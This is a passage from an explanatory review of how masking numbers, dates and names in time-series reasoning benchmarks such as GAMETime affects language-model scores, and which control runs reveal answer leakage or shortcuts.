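The ablation cannot separate these causes because it restored everything at once. Two more runs would help. The first would put the real names in the options but keep "Team A" and "Team B" in the question, so that a model could not match the options to the teams. If the gain disappeared, name matching was probably responsible. The second would use indexed labels throughout. Any gain over role labels would then come from following individual players, since the model would have no real names to recognise.

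## How are numbers and dates masked, and what does it do to scores?

Numbers in the text reveal little about the answer in GAMETime's standard sports questions, because the series is a win probability, which the play descriptions do not mention. But a news report, such as a weekly one on petrol, may contain a price that also appears in the series.

### GAMETime's rule for news

Tan and colleagues used existing collections of series and text for their questions outside sport. The Bitcoin prices are daily and run from 1 January 2023 to 1 February 2024, and their events are headlines from outlets such as Bloomberg and Yahoo Finance. The petrol and influenza series are weekly, and the trade series is monthly. For these three series, the events are factual statements that the makers of an earlier dataset, Time-MMD, took from news stories and official reports.

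The masking rule replaces every number in an event's text, including dates, prices and trading volumes, with a symbol such as α. It does not change the numbers in the series.

Suppose Bitcoin closed at $44,900 on 13 May and at $41,300 on 14 May, and the right option contains this invented headline:

> Bitcoin drops 8% to $41,300 on 14 May after exchange halts withdrawals for 3 hours

After masking, it would look something like this:

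> Bitcoin drops α to α on α after exchange halts withdrawals for α hours

Tan and colleagues do not print a masked headline, so details such as whether the dollar sign survives are a guess.

A solver could match the original headline to the series in four ways. The price of $41,300 appears in both, and so does 14 May if the prompt prints dates beside the prices. The 8% fall matches the change between the two closing prices, and "drops" fits any fall. Masking removes the price, the date and the percentage, leaving only "drops" as a clue.

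Unlike the price and the date, the 8% does not appear in the series. To use it, a model has to calculate the change from $44,900 to $41,300, which is close to the skill being tested. The rule removes the 8% anyway, so the masked text no longer distinguishes a crash from a dip.

A program can easily find digits, but masking only digits would miss "halves", "two-year low" and "Christmas", which all contain information about a value or a date. Masking every digit could also damage text unrelated to the series, for example by turning the virus strain H1N1 into "HαNα" in the influenza reports.

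The rule applies only to the events, so dates may remain beside the series. The influenza prompt template has a date next to each value, and according to a caption in the paper, testers can keep or remove these dates depending on the subject. The paper does not specify which series kept them in the scored runs. If the dates stayed, a model could match a report about holiday travel to a December series, even though the report's own date had been replaced with α.

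Recall is a bigger risk here than in the sports questions, which all come from after the models' training cutoffs. The trade series starts in 1987, the petrol series in 1993 and the influenza series in 1997, and all three end in the spring of 2024. Most of this data, and most of the Bitcoin series, is from before GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023.

### Scores with and without the numbers

Tan and colleagues tested 11 models with the numbers in the events left in (the Complete condition) and with symbols in their place (the Filtered condition). Each model answered 100 questions per subject in each condition. The table gives the scores of three models and the average of all 11, with the Complete score first.

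| Series | GPT-4o | DS-R1-distill-Qwen-32B | Mistral 22B | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol price | 97% → 52% | 98% → 49% | 57% → 24% | 83.6% → 40.1% |
| US trade | 91% → 50% | 93% → 47% | 54% → 27% | 78.6% → 35.8% |
| Influenza | 62% → 33% | 74% → 37% | 24% → 23% | 53.6% → 29.5% |
| Bitcoin price | 84% → 65% | 62% → 39% | 28% → 27% | 54.5% → 36.2% |

Masking lowered all 44 scores. GPT-4o lost 45 percentage points on petrol, 41 on trade, 29 on influenza and 19 on Bitcoin. The standard errors of these gaps are between 5 and 7 points, so the choice of questions cannot explain any of them. On average, the models lost about three-fifths of their score above chance on Bitcoin and about five-sixths on influenza.

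Mistral 22B, one of the weakest models in the group, scored between 23% and 27% when the numbers were masked, which is no better than guessing. With the numbers in place, it still did no better than guessing on influenza and Bitcoin, but it scored 57% on petrol and 54% on trade. Since it showed no ability to relate events to a series, it presumably improved on petrol and trade by finding the same figure in the series and in one of the options. These scores don't show whether the stronger models lost only a shortcut of this kind, or also information that a careful reader would have needed.

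A model that guessed on 100 questions would usually score between 17% and 33%, a wider range than for the 200 questions used in sport. GPT-4o scored 33% on influenza, at the top of that range. A guessing model would score at least that high between 4% and 5% of the time, and the 95% interval around GPT-4o's score, 24.6% to 42.7%, includes chance level.

Half of the 44 masked scores are above this range. Eight of the 11 models exceeded it on petrol, six on trade and six on Bitcoin, but only two exceeded it on influenza, with 34% and 37%. Four models scored 33% or more on influenza, which would be unlikely if every model had guessed. The influenza scores are therefore probably not all luck, though any skill they reflect is slight.

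Tan and colleagues describe the masked results more favourably than this. In the main text, they call the models' reasoning ability "moderate" and say GPT-4o is consistently above 50%, while in an appendix they call the ability "strong". But GPT-4o was above 50% only on petrol and Bitcoin, exactly at 50% on trade and far below it on influenza. Only one of the other 40 masked scores exceeded 50%, at 51%. "Moderate" fairly describes the best models on petrol and trade, but "strong" is hard to defend for any subject except perhaps Bitcoin, and there only for GPT-4o.

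GPT-4o was the only model to score above 40% on the masked Bitcoin questions. DS-R1-distill-Qwen-32B scored 39%, though it easily beat GPT-4o on masked basketball. It therefore seems unlikely that GPT-4o led on Bitcoin because it was better at relating events to changes in a series. It may have known more about the events of 2023, which could help because a Bitcoin price narrows down the date and masked headlines can still name companies and people.

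The Bitcoin questions also draw on little data. A series of 397 days contains at most 39 separate ten-day stretches, so 100 questions must overlap. The trade series, with 423 months, has the same problem. Overlap does not help a model that guesses each answer independently, but if GPT-4o remembered one eventful month well, it could have used that memory to answer several questions correctly.

The 11 models did not include o1, the best model in the sports tests. Newer models may do much better on the masked questions, but they would also be better at finding a matching number, so masking would be no less necessary.

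### What other masks preserve

The crudest method is to replace every number with the same symbol. The table shows this method and eight alternatives on an example in which a price was $60, $40, $60 and $100 on 3, 4, 7 and 14 March.

| Method | Result | What survives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared symbol | α, α, α, α | The fact that a number was there | Everything else |
| Indexed symbols | N1, N2, N1, N3 | Which values are equal | Order and size |
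| Ranks | 2, 1, 2, 3 | Order and equality | How far apart the values are |
| Multiplying by 3 | 180, 120, 180, 300 | Order, ratios and percentage changes | The real price level |
| Multiplying by 3 and adding 50 | 230, 170, 230, 350 | Order and the relative size of differences | Ratios and percentage changes |
| Z-scores | −0.23, −1.15, −0.23, 1.61 | Order and the relative size of differences | The level and the typical size of changes |
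| Bins (low is under $50) | High, low, high, high | Order between bins | Differences within a bin |
| Words for the size of each change | Ordinary fall, ordinary rise, large rise | Direction and rough size | The level and exact amounts |
| Relative day numbers | Day 0, Day 1, Day 4, Day 11 | Order and the intervals between dates | Weekday, season and year |

Testers should number indexed symbols in the order the values appear. Numbering them by size would reveal how the values rank, which is more than intended.

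One kind of rescaling multiplies every value x by the same positive constant a, giving y = ax. This preserves ratios, so a model can still calculate percentage changes. For example, multiplying by 3 turns a rise from $40 to $60 into a rise from 120 to 180, and both are increases of 50%. Amounts in different currencies, such as euros and dollars, need the same constant if the model has to compare them.

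Adding a second constant gives y = ax + b. The rise from $40 to $60 becomes a rise from 170 to 230, which is 35% instead of 50%. But b cancels when one value is subtracted from another, so a rise twice as large as another stays twice as large. In the example, the last two rises were $20 and $40, and after masking they are 60 and 120.

A z-score is a rescaling of this second type whose constants come from the data. The tester subtracts the mean of the values and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. Here the mean is 65 and the standard deviation is about 21.8, so the price of $100 becomes (100 − 65)/21.8, or 1.61.

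Z-scores can exaggerate changes if a tester calculates them separately for each question. If the petrol price moved by only a cent or two over ten weeks, dividing by the tiny standard deviation would make those movements look as large as those in a crisis. A model might then choose a report about a refinery fire over the correct one about a quiet market. Tan and colleagues use z-scores only to measure how similar two win-probability series are in shape, where the aim is to ignore differences of scale.

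Binning separates similar numbers when they fall on either side of a bin's edge. For example, prices of $49 and $51 fall into different bins, while $51 and $100 share one. Using more bins would reduce this problem but hide less information about the numbers.

Replacing dates with relative day numbers keeps the gaps between events, which matter if a report takes a few days to affect a price. It also hides the season, although an influenza series that rises and falls over a few months may reveal it. Day numbers do not always hide the weekday. Shares do not trade at weekends, so a series of trading days that regularly skips two day numbers shows where the weekends are.

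A mask that keeps a model from recalling numbers or dates may still let it match them between the text and the data. Suppose a tester multiplied every dollar amount in the Bitcoin question by 0.7, so that $41,300 became $28,910 in both the series and the headlines. A model could no longer look up the original price in memory, but it could match the two new figures as easily as the old ones. Relative day numbers have the same weakness if "Day 4" appears both beside the series and in a headline.

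GAMETime's rule does the reverse, leaving the real prices in the series, where a model might recognise them. A tester worried about both problems could rescale the series and replace prices and dates in the text with symbols. The invented headline might then keep its percentage, as in "Bitcoin drops 8% to α on α", since rescaling doesn't alter percentage changes and a model still has to calculate the 8% from the series. This would work best if the distractors also contained percentages, because otherwise the only option with one would stand out.

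### Changes described in words

Masking with words can keep some of the information that masking with α removes. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) used words in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, a forecasting test published in November. They gave AI models recent news about large American companies, with some background on the company and the market, and asked how each share would perform over the next five trading days.

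The researchers removed share prices and percentage price moves from the news and replaced dates with "recently" or "the latest quarter". They kept figures such as revenue and earnings per share, reasoning that "they are the news". They then checked the result with a second program, written without using the masking program's rules. They widened the masking rules several times after checks found leftover names, dates and price moves. After these changes, fewer than 0.5% of the descriptions contained a leftover name, share symbol or date.

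The researchers converted the numbers in the background using a "codebook", a fixed list that assigns words to ranges of values. A price move between one and two times the share's typical daily move is labelled "moderate", followed by the multiple. A model might see something like "moderate, 1.5 times a typical day's move" instead of "down 3%".

Dehkordi and colleagues calculate a share's move in these units in three steps.

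1. **Remove the general movement.** They subtract the part of the day's change that the whole market and the company's sector account for. Suppose a share falls by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1% and the sector by 1.5%. If the share normally moves in line with both, the market accounts for 1 point of the fall and the sector for another 0.5. That leaves a fall of 1.5%.
2. **Find the typical move.** They take the share's adjusted daily changes over the previous 126 trading days, about six months, and find the median distance from their middle value. They multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data.
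3. **Divide.** If the typical move is 1%, the fall of 1.5% is 1.5 typical moves, which is "moderate". For a more volatile share with a typical move of 3%, the same fall would be only half a typical move.

Using the median keeps a single crash from distorting the scale. The 126 days end the day before the move being measured, so a large move doesn't raise the typical move it is compared with. The researchers also set a minimum for the typical move, so that moves in very quiet shares aren't exaggerated as they can be with z-scores.

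Dehkordi and colleagues do not say why their codebook turns numbers into words. They may want to prevent recall, as with the rest of their masking, since an exact fall of, say, 7.31% could identify a particular share on a particular day. Another possible reason is that the codebook puts the background in the same units as the answers, which range from a fall of more than three typical moves to a rise of more than three.

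They did not test whether the words helped or hurt, for example by rerunning the forecasts with plain figures. They did compare masked and unmasked descriptions on 5,923 occasions for d1-ultra, one of the commercial models. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the day's price moves in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than random. The correlation was 0.026 with masking and 0.029 without. Masking seems to have lowered the score very little, but the model had little forecasting skill even without it.

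A matching test could use the same method. If Bitcoin's typical daily move were 2%, "drops 8% to $41,300" could become "drops by four times a typical day's move". This would hide the price but still distinguish a crash from a dip. The model would need to know the typical move or estimate it from the series. Ten days of prices are probably too few for a good estimate, so the tester would do better to supply the typical move.

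### The clock in football questions

In sport, times made more difference than any other numbers. Tan and colleagues reran their masked questions with a time beside each win probability, again with 200 questions per sport.

| Model | Football, no times | Football, with times | Basketball, no times | Basketball, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 75.5% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 52% | 25% | 24.5% |
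| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.5% | 69% | 36.5% | 39% |
| LLaMA3.1 70B | 26.5% | 71% | 40.5% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 74.5% | 44.5% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.5% | 46.5% | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 55.5% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| Average | 28.9% | 63.4% | 36.9% | 36.1% |

With the times included, the average football score rose by almost 35 percentage points, compared with 24 points from restoring the names. GPT-4o went from roughly chance to 75.5%, the same score o1 had achieved without the times. In basketball, the choice of questions could explain the change in every model's score.

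Tan and colleagues group the times with the game score as useful context, and sometimes they are useful. A touchdown changes the win probability more in the last minute than in the first, so a solver who knows the time can better judge which play fits a jump in that probability. The gaps between times also give clues, because the clock stops after an incomplete pass but usually keeps going until the next play after a run that ends in bounds.

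But the times could also leak the answer. Some football records open each play description with the game clock, as in "(9:41) (Shotgun) Dray pass short left". If GAMETime's football options look like this, a model could match the 9:41 in one option to the 9:41 beside the series and ignore the probabilities. Masking would not prevent this, because in the sports questions it replaces only names. The printed basketball options still contain numbers, such as the length of a shot.

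It is unclear whether the football options contain clock times, because the paper includes only basketball prompts. In Sportradar's *nfl push events*, a data feed for American football, one kick-off starts at 15:00 on the clock and ends at 14:50, but both times are in fields separate from the description, which opens with the kicker's name. ESPN, GAMETime's source, may arrange its descriptions differently.

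The scores suggest matching, though not conclusively. The gaps between times should help in basketball too, since two free throws, for example, happen with the clock stopped. But none of the seven models clearly benefited there, and it would be surprising if all of them could draw subtle conclusions from the clock in football but not in basketball. The score of the game, which seems at least as informative as the time, raised the football average by only 9 points.

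But matching ten clock times should be easy. GPT-4o got 97% of the petrol questions right when the figures were available to match, so 75.5% on the football questions seems low if every option contained its times. Perhaps only some descriptions include them, or the two sets of times are in different formats.

Anyone with the data could settle this by searching the football options for a colon between digits. If clock times turn up, the tester can delete them from the options and repeat the run. The tester could also replace the times beside the series with the number of seconds since the previous play. This would keep the gaps between plays, which a model can legitimately use, and leave no clock times to match.

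## How can a tester show that the model used the data?

Masking removes only the clues that a tester has thought of. A model might still find the right option from a leftover team code or clock time, so a good score on masked questions does not prove that it used the series. A more direct test is a control condition, in which the tester removes or changes the series, leaves the rest of the question unchanged, and checks whether the score falls.

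### Removing or replacing the series

Tan and colleagues ran two such controls on GAMETime, with the names still masked. In Remove, the model receives the four options but no win probabilities. In Replace, it receives win probabilities from another game. GPT-4o's basketball score fell from 41% to 28.5% in Remove and to 24% in Replace, both close to chance.

The table gives the Remove scores of all seven models tested. It also includes a run called Reorder, in which the model has the right series but the distractors are shuffled copies of the true events.

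| Model | Basketball, standard | Remove | Reorder | Football, standard | Remove | Reorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 28.5% | 69.5% | 29% | 18.5% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 21% | 39% | 25% | 24.5% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.5% | 24.5% | 66% | 30.5% | 25% | 54% |
| LLaMA3.1 70B | 40.5% | 26.5% | 47.5% | 26.5% | 20.5% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.5% | 22.5% | 59% | 33% | 27.5% | 43.5% |
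| Phi-4 14B | 43% | 25% | 47% | 29.5% | 25% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.5% | 22% | 44.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 33% |
| Average | 36.9% | 24.3% | 53.2% | 28.9% | 23.8% | 43.9% |

Of the 14 Remove scores, 13 are in the range that guessing would usually produce (19% to 31%). GPT-4o's 18.5% in football is just below it, but one exception in 14 is unremarkable. These models therefore found few if any clues to the right answer in the masked options. GPT-4o's loss of 12.5 points in basketball is more than twice its standard error, so the series clearly helped it.

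Remove is less informative in football, because most of the models scored barely above chance on the standard test. A low standard score might mean that the models cannot read the series, or that the series does not contain enough information to answer the question. Testing people can help separate these explanations.

Remove leaves an odd prompt that asks about win probabilities but contains none, and a model might refuse to answer or always choose the same letter. Replace guards against this because a prompt with a replacement series looks normal. But the new series may happen to resemble the old one or fit one of the distractors, so a tester needs many questions for these accidents to average out.

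These runs did not include o1, which might use cues that GPT-4o did not. Therefore, o1's 83% score in basketball needs its own Remove run, as does any newer model's score.

### Why shuffled events raise the score

Tan and colleagues designed Reorder to test whether models can use logical inconsistencies to reject options. It raised the average score by 16 points in basketball and 15 in football, which suggests that they can. But a model can often detect an inconsistency without looking at the series. For example, an option that lists "free throw 2 of 2" before "free throw 1 of 2" is wrong regardless of the win probability.

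A simplified calculation shows how far this could take a model. Suppose the true sequence contains two pairs of events that must come in a certain order, such as two free throws, and a missed shot and its rebound. A random shuffle keeps each pair in order half the time, so a distractor keeps both with probability 1/4. Now suppose a model rejects every option with a pair out of order and guesses among the rest. If s is the probability that a distractor survives, the model's expected score is:

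(1 − (1 − s)⁴) / 4s

With s = 1/4, the expected score is 68%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 69.5%, and a model could get it without using any win probabilities. With only one such pair, s is 1/2 and the expected score is 47%. Some real sequences contain no such pairs, while others have stricter constraints because a rebound has to come straight after a miss.

The football scores also suggest that GPT-4o relied on coherence. It was near chance on the standard football questions but scored 60% on Reorder. If it could not match the series to one of four different sets of plays, it probably could not match it to the right ordering of a single set either.

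Running Reorder without the series would show whether GPT-4o's score came from the series or from coherence, but Tan and colleagues do not report such a run. Their Remove run used distractors from other games, so its result does not apply to Reorder. If GPT-4o still scored about 70% on the shuffled basketball options with no series, coherence would explain its score. A drop to about 25% would mean it had relied on the series, and a score in between would show how much each contributed.

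Shuffled distractors could still be useful if their plays followed a plausible order for a basketball game. All four options would contain the same plays, so a model could not succeed just by noticing that a rising series needs more good plays for Team A. A tester could swap whole possessions by the same team, keeping each miss with its rebound, and then use Remove to check that the new options don't reveal the answer.

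### Answering from the options alone

Some of the GAMETime researchers had already found that models could do well without the data. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions about invented time series, such as a coffee shop's sales over a day. Four models scored between 78% and 93% without the series, and almost exactly the same with it.

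The researchers then had GPT-4 write questions comparing two series, and discarded the almost half that GPT-3.5 could answer without seeing either series. This brought the LLaMA models down to about chance. But GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the series and 52.7% with them, though having written the questions may have helped it. Filtering questions with one model does not guarantee that a stronger model will need the data to answer them.

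Writing questions more carefully can make them harder to answer without the data. In *MMTS-BENCH*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy without the series was 57% on questions that a model wrote in one step, compared with 37.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 44% with a three-stage procedure, in which the model first described the series and had to justify its answers. After expert review it fell to 35%, about the level of guessing.

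*QuAnTS* (2025), another set of questions about time series, also includes the reverse control, in which the model receives the series but not the question. The model scored 49% on yes-or-no questions and 33% on multiple-choice ones, both close to chance. GAMETime needs this control less because its question is always the same.

In general knowledge tests, it is not always a fault if a model picks the right answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three popular benchmarks. All 12 models beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning included superficial tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but also attempts to work out the missing question. When a model made such an attempt on ARC, the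 question it inferred matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered incorrectly.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into a tool for checking benchmarks. The tool reports a shortcut only if models can answer from the options alone and guess incorrectly what the question was.

In a matching test, the question never changes, and the missing part is a series. If the options are four real stretches of play, a model can't work out which one the tester chose by reasoning about basketball. If it scores above chance from the options alone, something in them must be giving the answer away.

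A model might also be too weak to notice a cue that a trained one would find. *MMTA* (2026), a benchmark that combines series, text and images, distinguishes removing an input only at test time, which measures how much a trained model relies on it, from retraining without it, which measures what it contributes. On one set of medical data, retraining without the series did not hurt performance, because the written reports and X-rays carried more of the information. For GAMETime, a tester could train a small model on the options alone. Chance-level accuracy on new questions would then be stronger evidence against hidden cues than a Remove run with an untrained model.

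### How different should the distractors be?

GAMETime's standard distractors, chosen at random from other games, have an advantage in the options-only test. If the tester draws all four options the same way and from the same seasons, the correct one should not look different from the rest on average.

But random distractors vary in difficulty. If the win probability rises steadily, an option full of Team A's mistakes is easier to reject than one with a similar run of good plays. Tan and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they controlled how much the series each distractor came from differed from the one in the question.

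To calculate the distance between two series of ten values, they converted each to z-scores, squared the difference at each step, added up the squares and took the square root. They scaled the distances to run from 0 to 1 and used seven levels, from 0.4 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. About 91% of pairs of series were at least 0.4 apart. The right answer and its series stayed the same at every level, so only the distractors changed.

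Accuracy rose slightly as the series became more different. We would expect this from a model that uses the series, but a slight trend is weak evidence by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the trend disappeared when the tester removed the series, because distractors chosen for their distance might also look different as text.

The distance measure may be part of the reason why the trend is so slight. For two z-scored series of n values with correlation r, the squared distance is:

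D² = 2n(1 − r)

The distance therefore depends only on how closely the two series rise and fall together around their averages. If the largest distance in the data is near the theoretical maximum, a scaled distance of 0.4 means a correlation of about 0.68, 0.7 means almost no correlation, and 1 means the series are mirror images.

A solver, however, has to match each event to a change between two values. Consider these two invented series:

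| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First series | 40% | 46% | 44% | 50% | 48% | 54% | 52% | 58% | 56% | 62% |
| Second series | 40% | 38% | 44% | 42% | 48% | 46% | 52% | 50% | 56% | 54% |

Whenever one series rises, the other falls, so a careful solver could easily tell their events apart. But both drift upwards overall, which gives them a correlation of 0.79 and a scaled distance of about 0.33. By this measure, they are more alike than any pair at the seven levels. Calculating the distance from the changes in each series instead of the values would fit the task better.

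In *BEDTime*, Sen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) asked models to match a series to one of four descriptions of its shape, and chose the most dissimilar distractors they could find. They measured dissimilarity in four ways, one based on the descriptions and three on the series, and the overall pattern of results stayed the same. Even with these easy distractors, GPT-4o scored only 52% to 73% when it received the series as plain text.

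Yin and colleagues made their distractors harder by taking series from different subjects with overlapping ranges of values. The best models still matched series to descriptions 95% to 99% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to simple clues such as the highest and lowest values, so a model may score well on such a test with little understanding of how the series develops.

Making distractors harder can also introduce flawed questions. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found that the model-written distractors in MMLU-Pro, a revised general knowledge test, lowered scores but also introduced implausible options and questions with more than one right answer. In GAMETime, two stretches of play with nearly identical series might both fit the question.

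### Checking whether answers follow the series

An overall score may not show what happens to individual answers. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested four specialised systems on 2,600 questions from existing benchmarks. They ran each question with the original series and then changed the series in six ways: shuffling its values, replacing them all with their average, substituting random noise, swapping in a series from a similar question, removing the series, and setting every value to zero.

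On questions about patterns, one system, ChatTS, scored 59.9% with the series and 59.2% without it. The series changed about 30% of its answers but had little effect on its accuracy, because roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Models can also score differently even if none of them can tell the cases apart. When Chen and colleagues removed the series from questions about whether it contained an anomaly, three systems called every series normal and scored 45.6%, while ChatTS called every one anomalous and scored 54.4%. A tester can detect this behavior by counting how often a model gives each answer.

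A swap can also change which answer is right. For some questions comparing two series, Chen and colleagues could calculate the new answer exactly. Swapping changed the right answer in 67 cases. TimeOmni-1 gave the new answer in 63% of them and the old one in 24%, while Time-MQA gave the new answer in 45% and the old one in 27%. Scoring only against the old answer would have counted the correct updates as errors.

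GAMETime would allow a particularly clean version of this test, because every distractor drawn from another game has its own series of win probabilities. The tester could show the same four options four times, each time with the series for a different option. A model that ignored the series would make its choices without using the only thing that changed, so it would average 25% however strong the cues in the options were. A higher score would have to come from a connection between the series and the options.

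That connection might still be a shortcut, such as a clock time that appears in both the text and the data. To check, the tester can delete the win probabilities and leave the times. If GPT-4o still scored 75.5% on football, the times alone would explain the score.

Reading a model's explanation can't replace these controls. Chen and colleagues checked the numerical claims two of the systems made in their reasoning and found that the data supported only about half of them. In one case, TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated ranges of 14 for one series and about 7.29 for another, then concluded that the second range was larger.

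### The minimum set of controls

Four controls would cover the main possibilities. The tester should run them on every model whose score matters and repeat the options-only run whenever the distractors change. With 200 questions, a small leak could go unnoticed because a score of 30% is still within the range of guessing. About 300 questions reduce the margin of error to 5 points either way, and about 830 reduce it to 3.

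| Control | If the score falls to chance | If the score stays well above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Options only, with no series, dates or times | The model found no usable cue in the options | The options give the answer away, and the tester should fix them |
| The same options with each option's own series in turn, scored against the new right answer | The model's answers do not follow the series | The answers depend on the series or on something printed with it |
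| Dates or times kept, values removed | The model needs the values | The dates or times are enough to answer some questions |
| Values of the series shuffled, scored against the original answer | The model uses the order of the values | The model can answer from the general level or spread of the values |

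## Which relationships must survive for the model to reason?

A model may fail a masked question because it reasons badly, or because the mask removed a fact that any solver would need. Which facts a solver needs depends on the question, but five relationships come up often:

| Relationship | A question that depends on it | A mask that keeps it | A mask that loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side someone is on | Did this basket help Team A? | Player from Team A | Player |
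| Whether two mentions are the same person | Has this player committed six fouls? | Player B3 | Player from Team B |
| Which value is larger | Did the price rise? | Lower price, higher price | Price 1, price 2 |
| How far apart two dates are | Did the price fall within a week of the report? | Day 0, Day 4 | Date 1, date 2 |
| What kind of thing something is | Could this object cast a shadow on the Earth? | Moon 1 | Location 1 |

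### Sides and individuals in a basketball game

GAMETime's role labels show a player's team but not which player it is, as in "Player from team B enters the game for Player from team B". The labels are enough for interpreting a single swing in the win probability, but not for tracking a player's fouls, since six fouls by one player look the same as one foul each by six teammates.

Indexed labels would distinguish the two cases, but only if the prompt included all six fouls. A standard GAMETime question covers just ten events, so most of a player's earlier fouls would be missing.

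A role label can also put a player on the wrong team. In a basketball prompt printed by Tan and colleagues, one option starts with "Player from team A lost ball turnover (Player from team A steals)". Players steal the ball from opponents, so the second player must be from Team B. Perhaps the masking program gave every player in a description the same team, which works for assists and substitutions but not for steals. The error probably doesn't give away the answer, since it could occur in any of the four options. But it credits Team A with a steal when Team A lost the ball, which could confuse a model about which team benefited. A tester can find such errors by checking that the player who steals the ball and the player who loses it are always on different teams.

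### What indexed labels cost on eleven benchmarks

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of masking by giving five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, once in the original wording and once masked. The subjects included school science, medicine and translation.

A separate language model found the names, places, amounts and other identifying details and replaced them with indexed labels. For example, "London" became "LOC-1" throughout a question and "Berlin" became "LOC-2". Before scoring, a program changed any labels in the tested model's reply back into the original words.

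The table shows four of the benchmarks and the average of all eleven. The original score comes first, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Teuken 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| RGB (answering from retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.53 → 0.31 |
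| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.45 → 0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.21 → 0.18 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.46 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.26 |

The number of masked items does not explain these differences. A MuSR question contains about 67 mentions of names and other details, and an RGB question about 79, yet masking hardly affected scores on MuSR but halved the average score on RGB. Across the eleven benchmarks, Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of mentions and the drop in score.

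They also compared different masks on three of the benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini. The MuSR results suggest that a model needs to be able to tell individuals apart:

| Mask | "London" becomes | MuSR score |
|---|---|---|
| None | London | 0.73 |
| Indexed label | LOC-1 | 0.70 |
| Category label | [CITY] | 0.58 |
| Redaction | [REDACTED] | 0.52 |

The unmasked score is 0.73 in this comparison but 0.70 in the paper's main results, so indexed labels lowered GPT-4o mini's score by at most 3 points. Category labels lowered it by another 12 points, more than three standard errors with 375 questions. The average MuSR question mentions about nine different people, places or other things, each nearly eight times. If every person is labeled "[PERSON]", a solver can't follow any of them through the story.

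Random strings such as "Xj92Lp" also distinguish individuals, but they don't show what kind of thing each one is. Across the three benchmarks, they did about as well as indexed labels or slightly worse.

Some of the 12 points may have nothing to do with reasoning. If a question asks which of two people committed a crime and both names are replaced with "[PERSON]", the answer options are identical. The scoring program also can't turn "[PERSON]" back into a particular name, as Deußer and colleagues acknowledge.

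The fall on RGB is harder to explain, because indexed labels should often be enough for this kind of task. A model that reads that PERSON-4 won a prize can answer "PERSON-4", and the program can restore the name. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the labels made it harder to combine information from several documents. But the masking tool may also have given the same person different labels in the question and the documents, or the models may have written labels in a form the program could not convert. An RGB question contains about 35 different masked items, so there were many opportunities for such errors.

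TruthfulQA scores rose for four of the five models. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in the questions had triggered false claims, and that hiding the names prevented this. In one of their examples, however, hiding a name made the answer worse. A model correctly answered the United Kingdom when asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, but when "Europe" became "LOC-4", it gave a placeholder of its own, "COUNTRY NAME". The label still distinguished Europe from other places, but the question couldn't be answered without identifying the place as Europe.

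Deußer and colleagues warned GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised and might lack context, but neither a short nor a long version of the warning consistently improved its scores on the three benchmarks. This is not surprising if masking removed a fact the model needed, since a warning does not supply it.

They also conclude that stronger models rely more on names, but the evidence for this is weak. They base it on Qwen2.5 72B losing 6.9 points on average and Teuken 7B only 2.3. More than half of Qwen's loss comes from RGB alone. Without RGB, every model except Teuken lost roughly 2 to 3 points. Teuken lost almost nothing, but it had scored about zero on two of the benchmarks even before masking.

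### Flaws in the masked questions

Some of the losses came from mistakes in the masking. For example, one medical question described a man with infertility and asked which class of proteins was faulty. The masking tool replaced three of the four answer options with "PROD-1", "PROD-2" and "PROD-3", so only option A was still readable. It also replaced "his wife" with an invented name, Azalea Kahler, which removed the relationship between the two people.

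The model said that it could not judge the hidden options and leaned towards A. It received full marks, although the correct answer is C in the key that Deußer and colleagues printed with the question. By that key, the improvement was a scoring error, though they describe it as a coincidence.

A physics question had a different scoring problem. The model chose option D both times, but it scored zero when it wrote out the option's text and full marks when it wrote only the letter. Scoring errors like this can raise or lower the measured effect of masking. Mistakes in the options also left some masked questions with no findable answer.

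All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle labels better, but no model can recover an option that the mask has deleted.

### The euro and the eclipse

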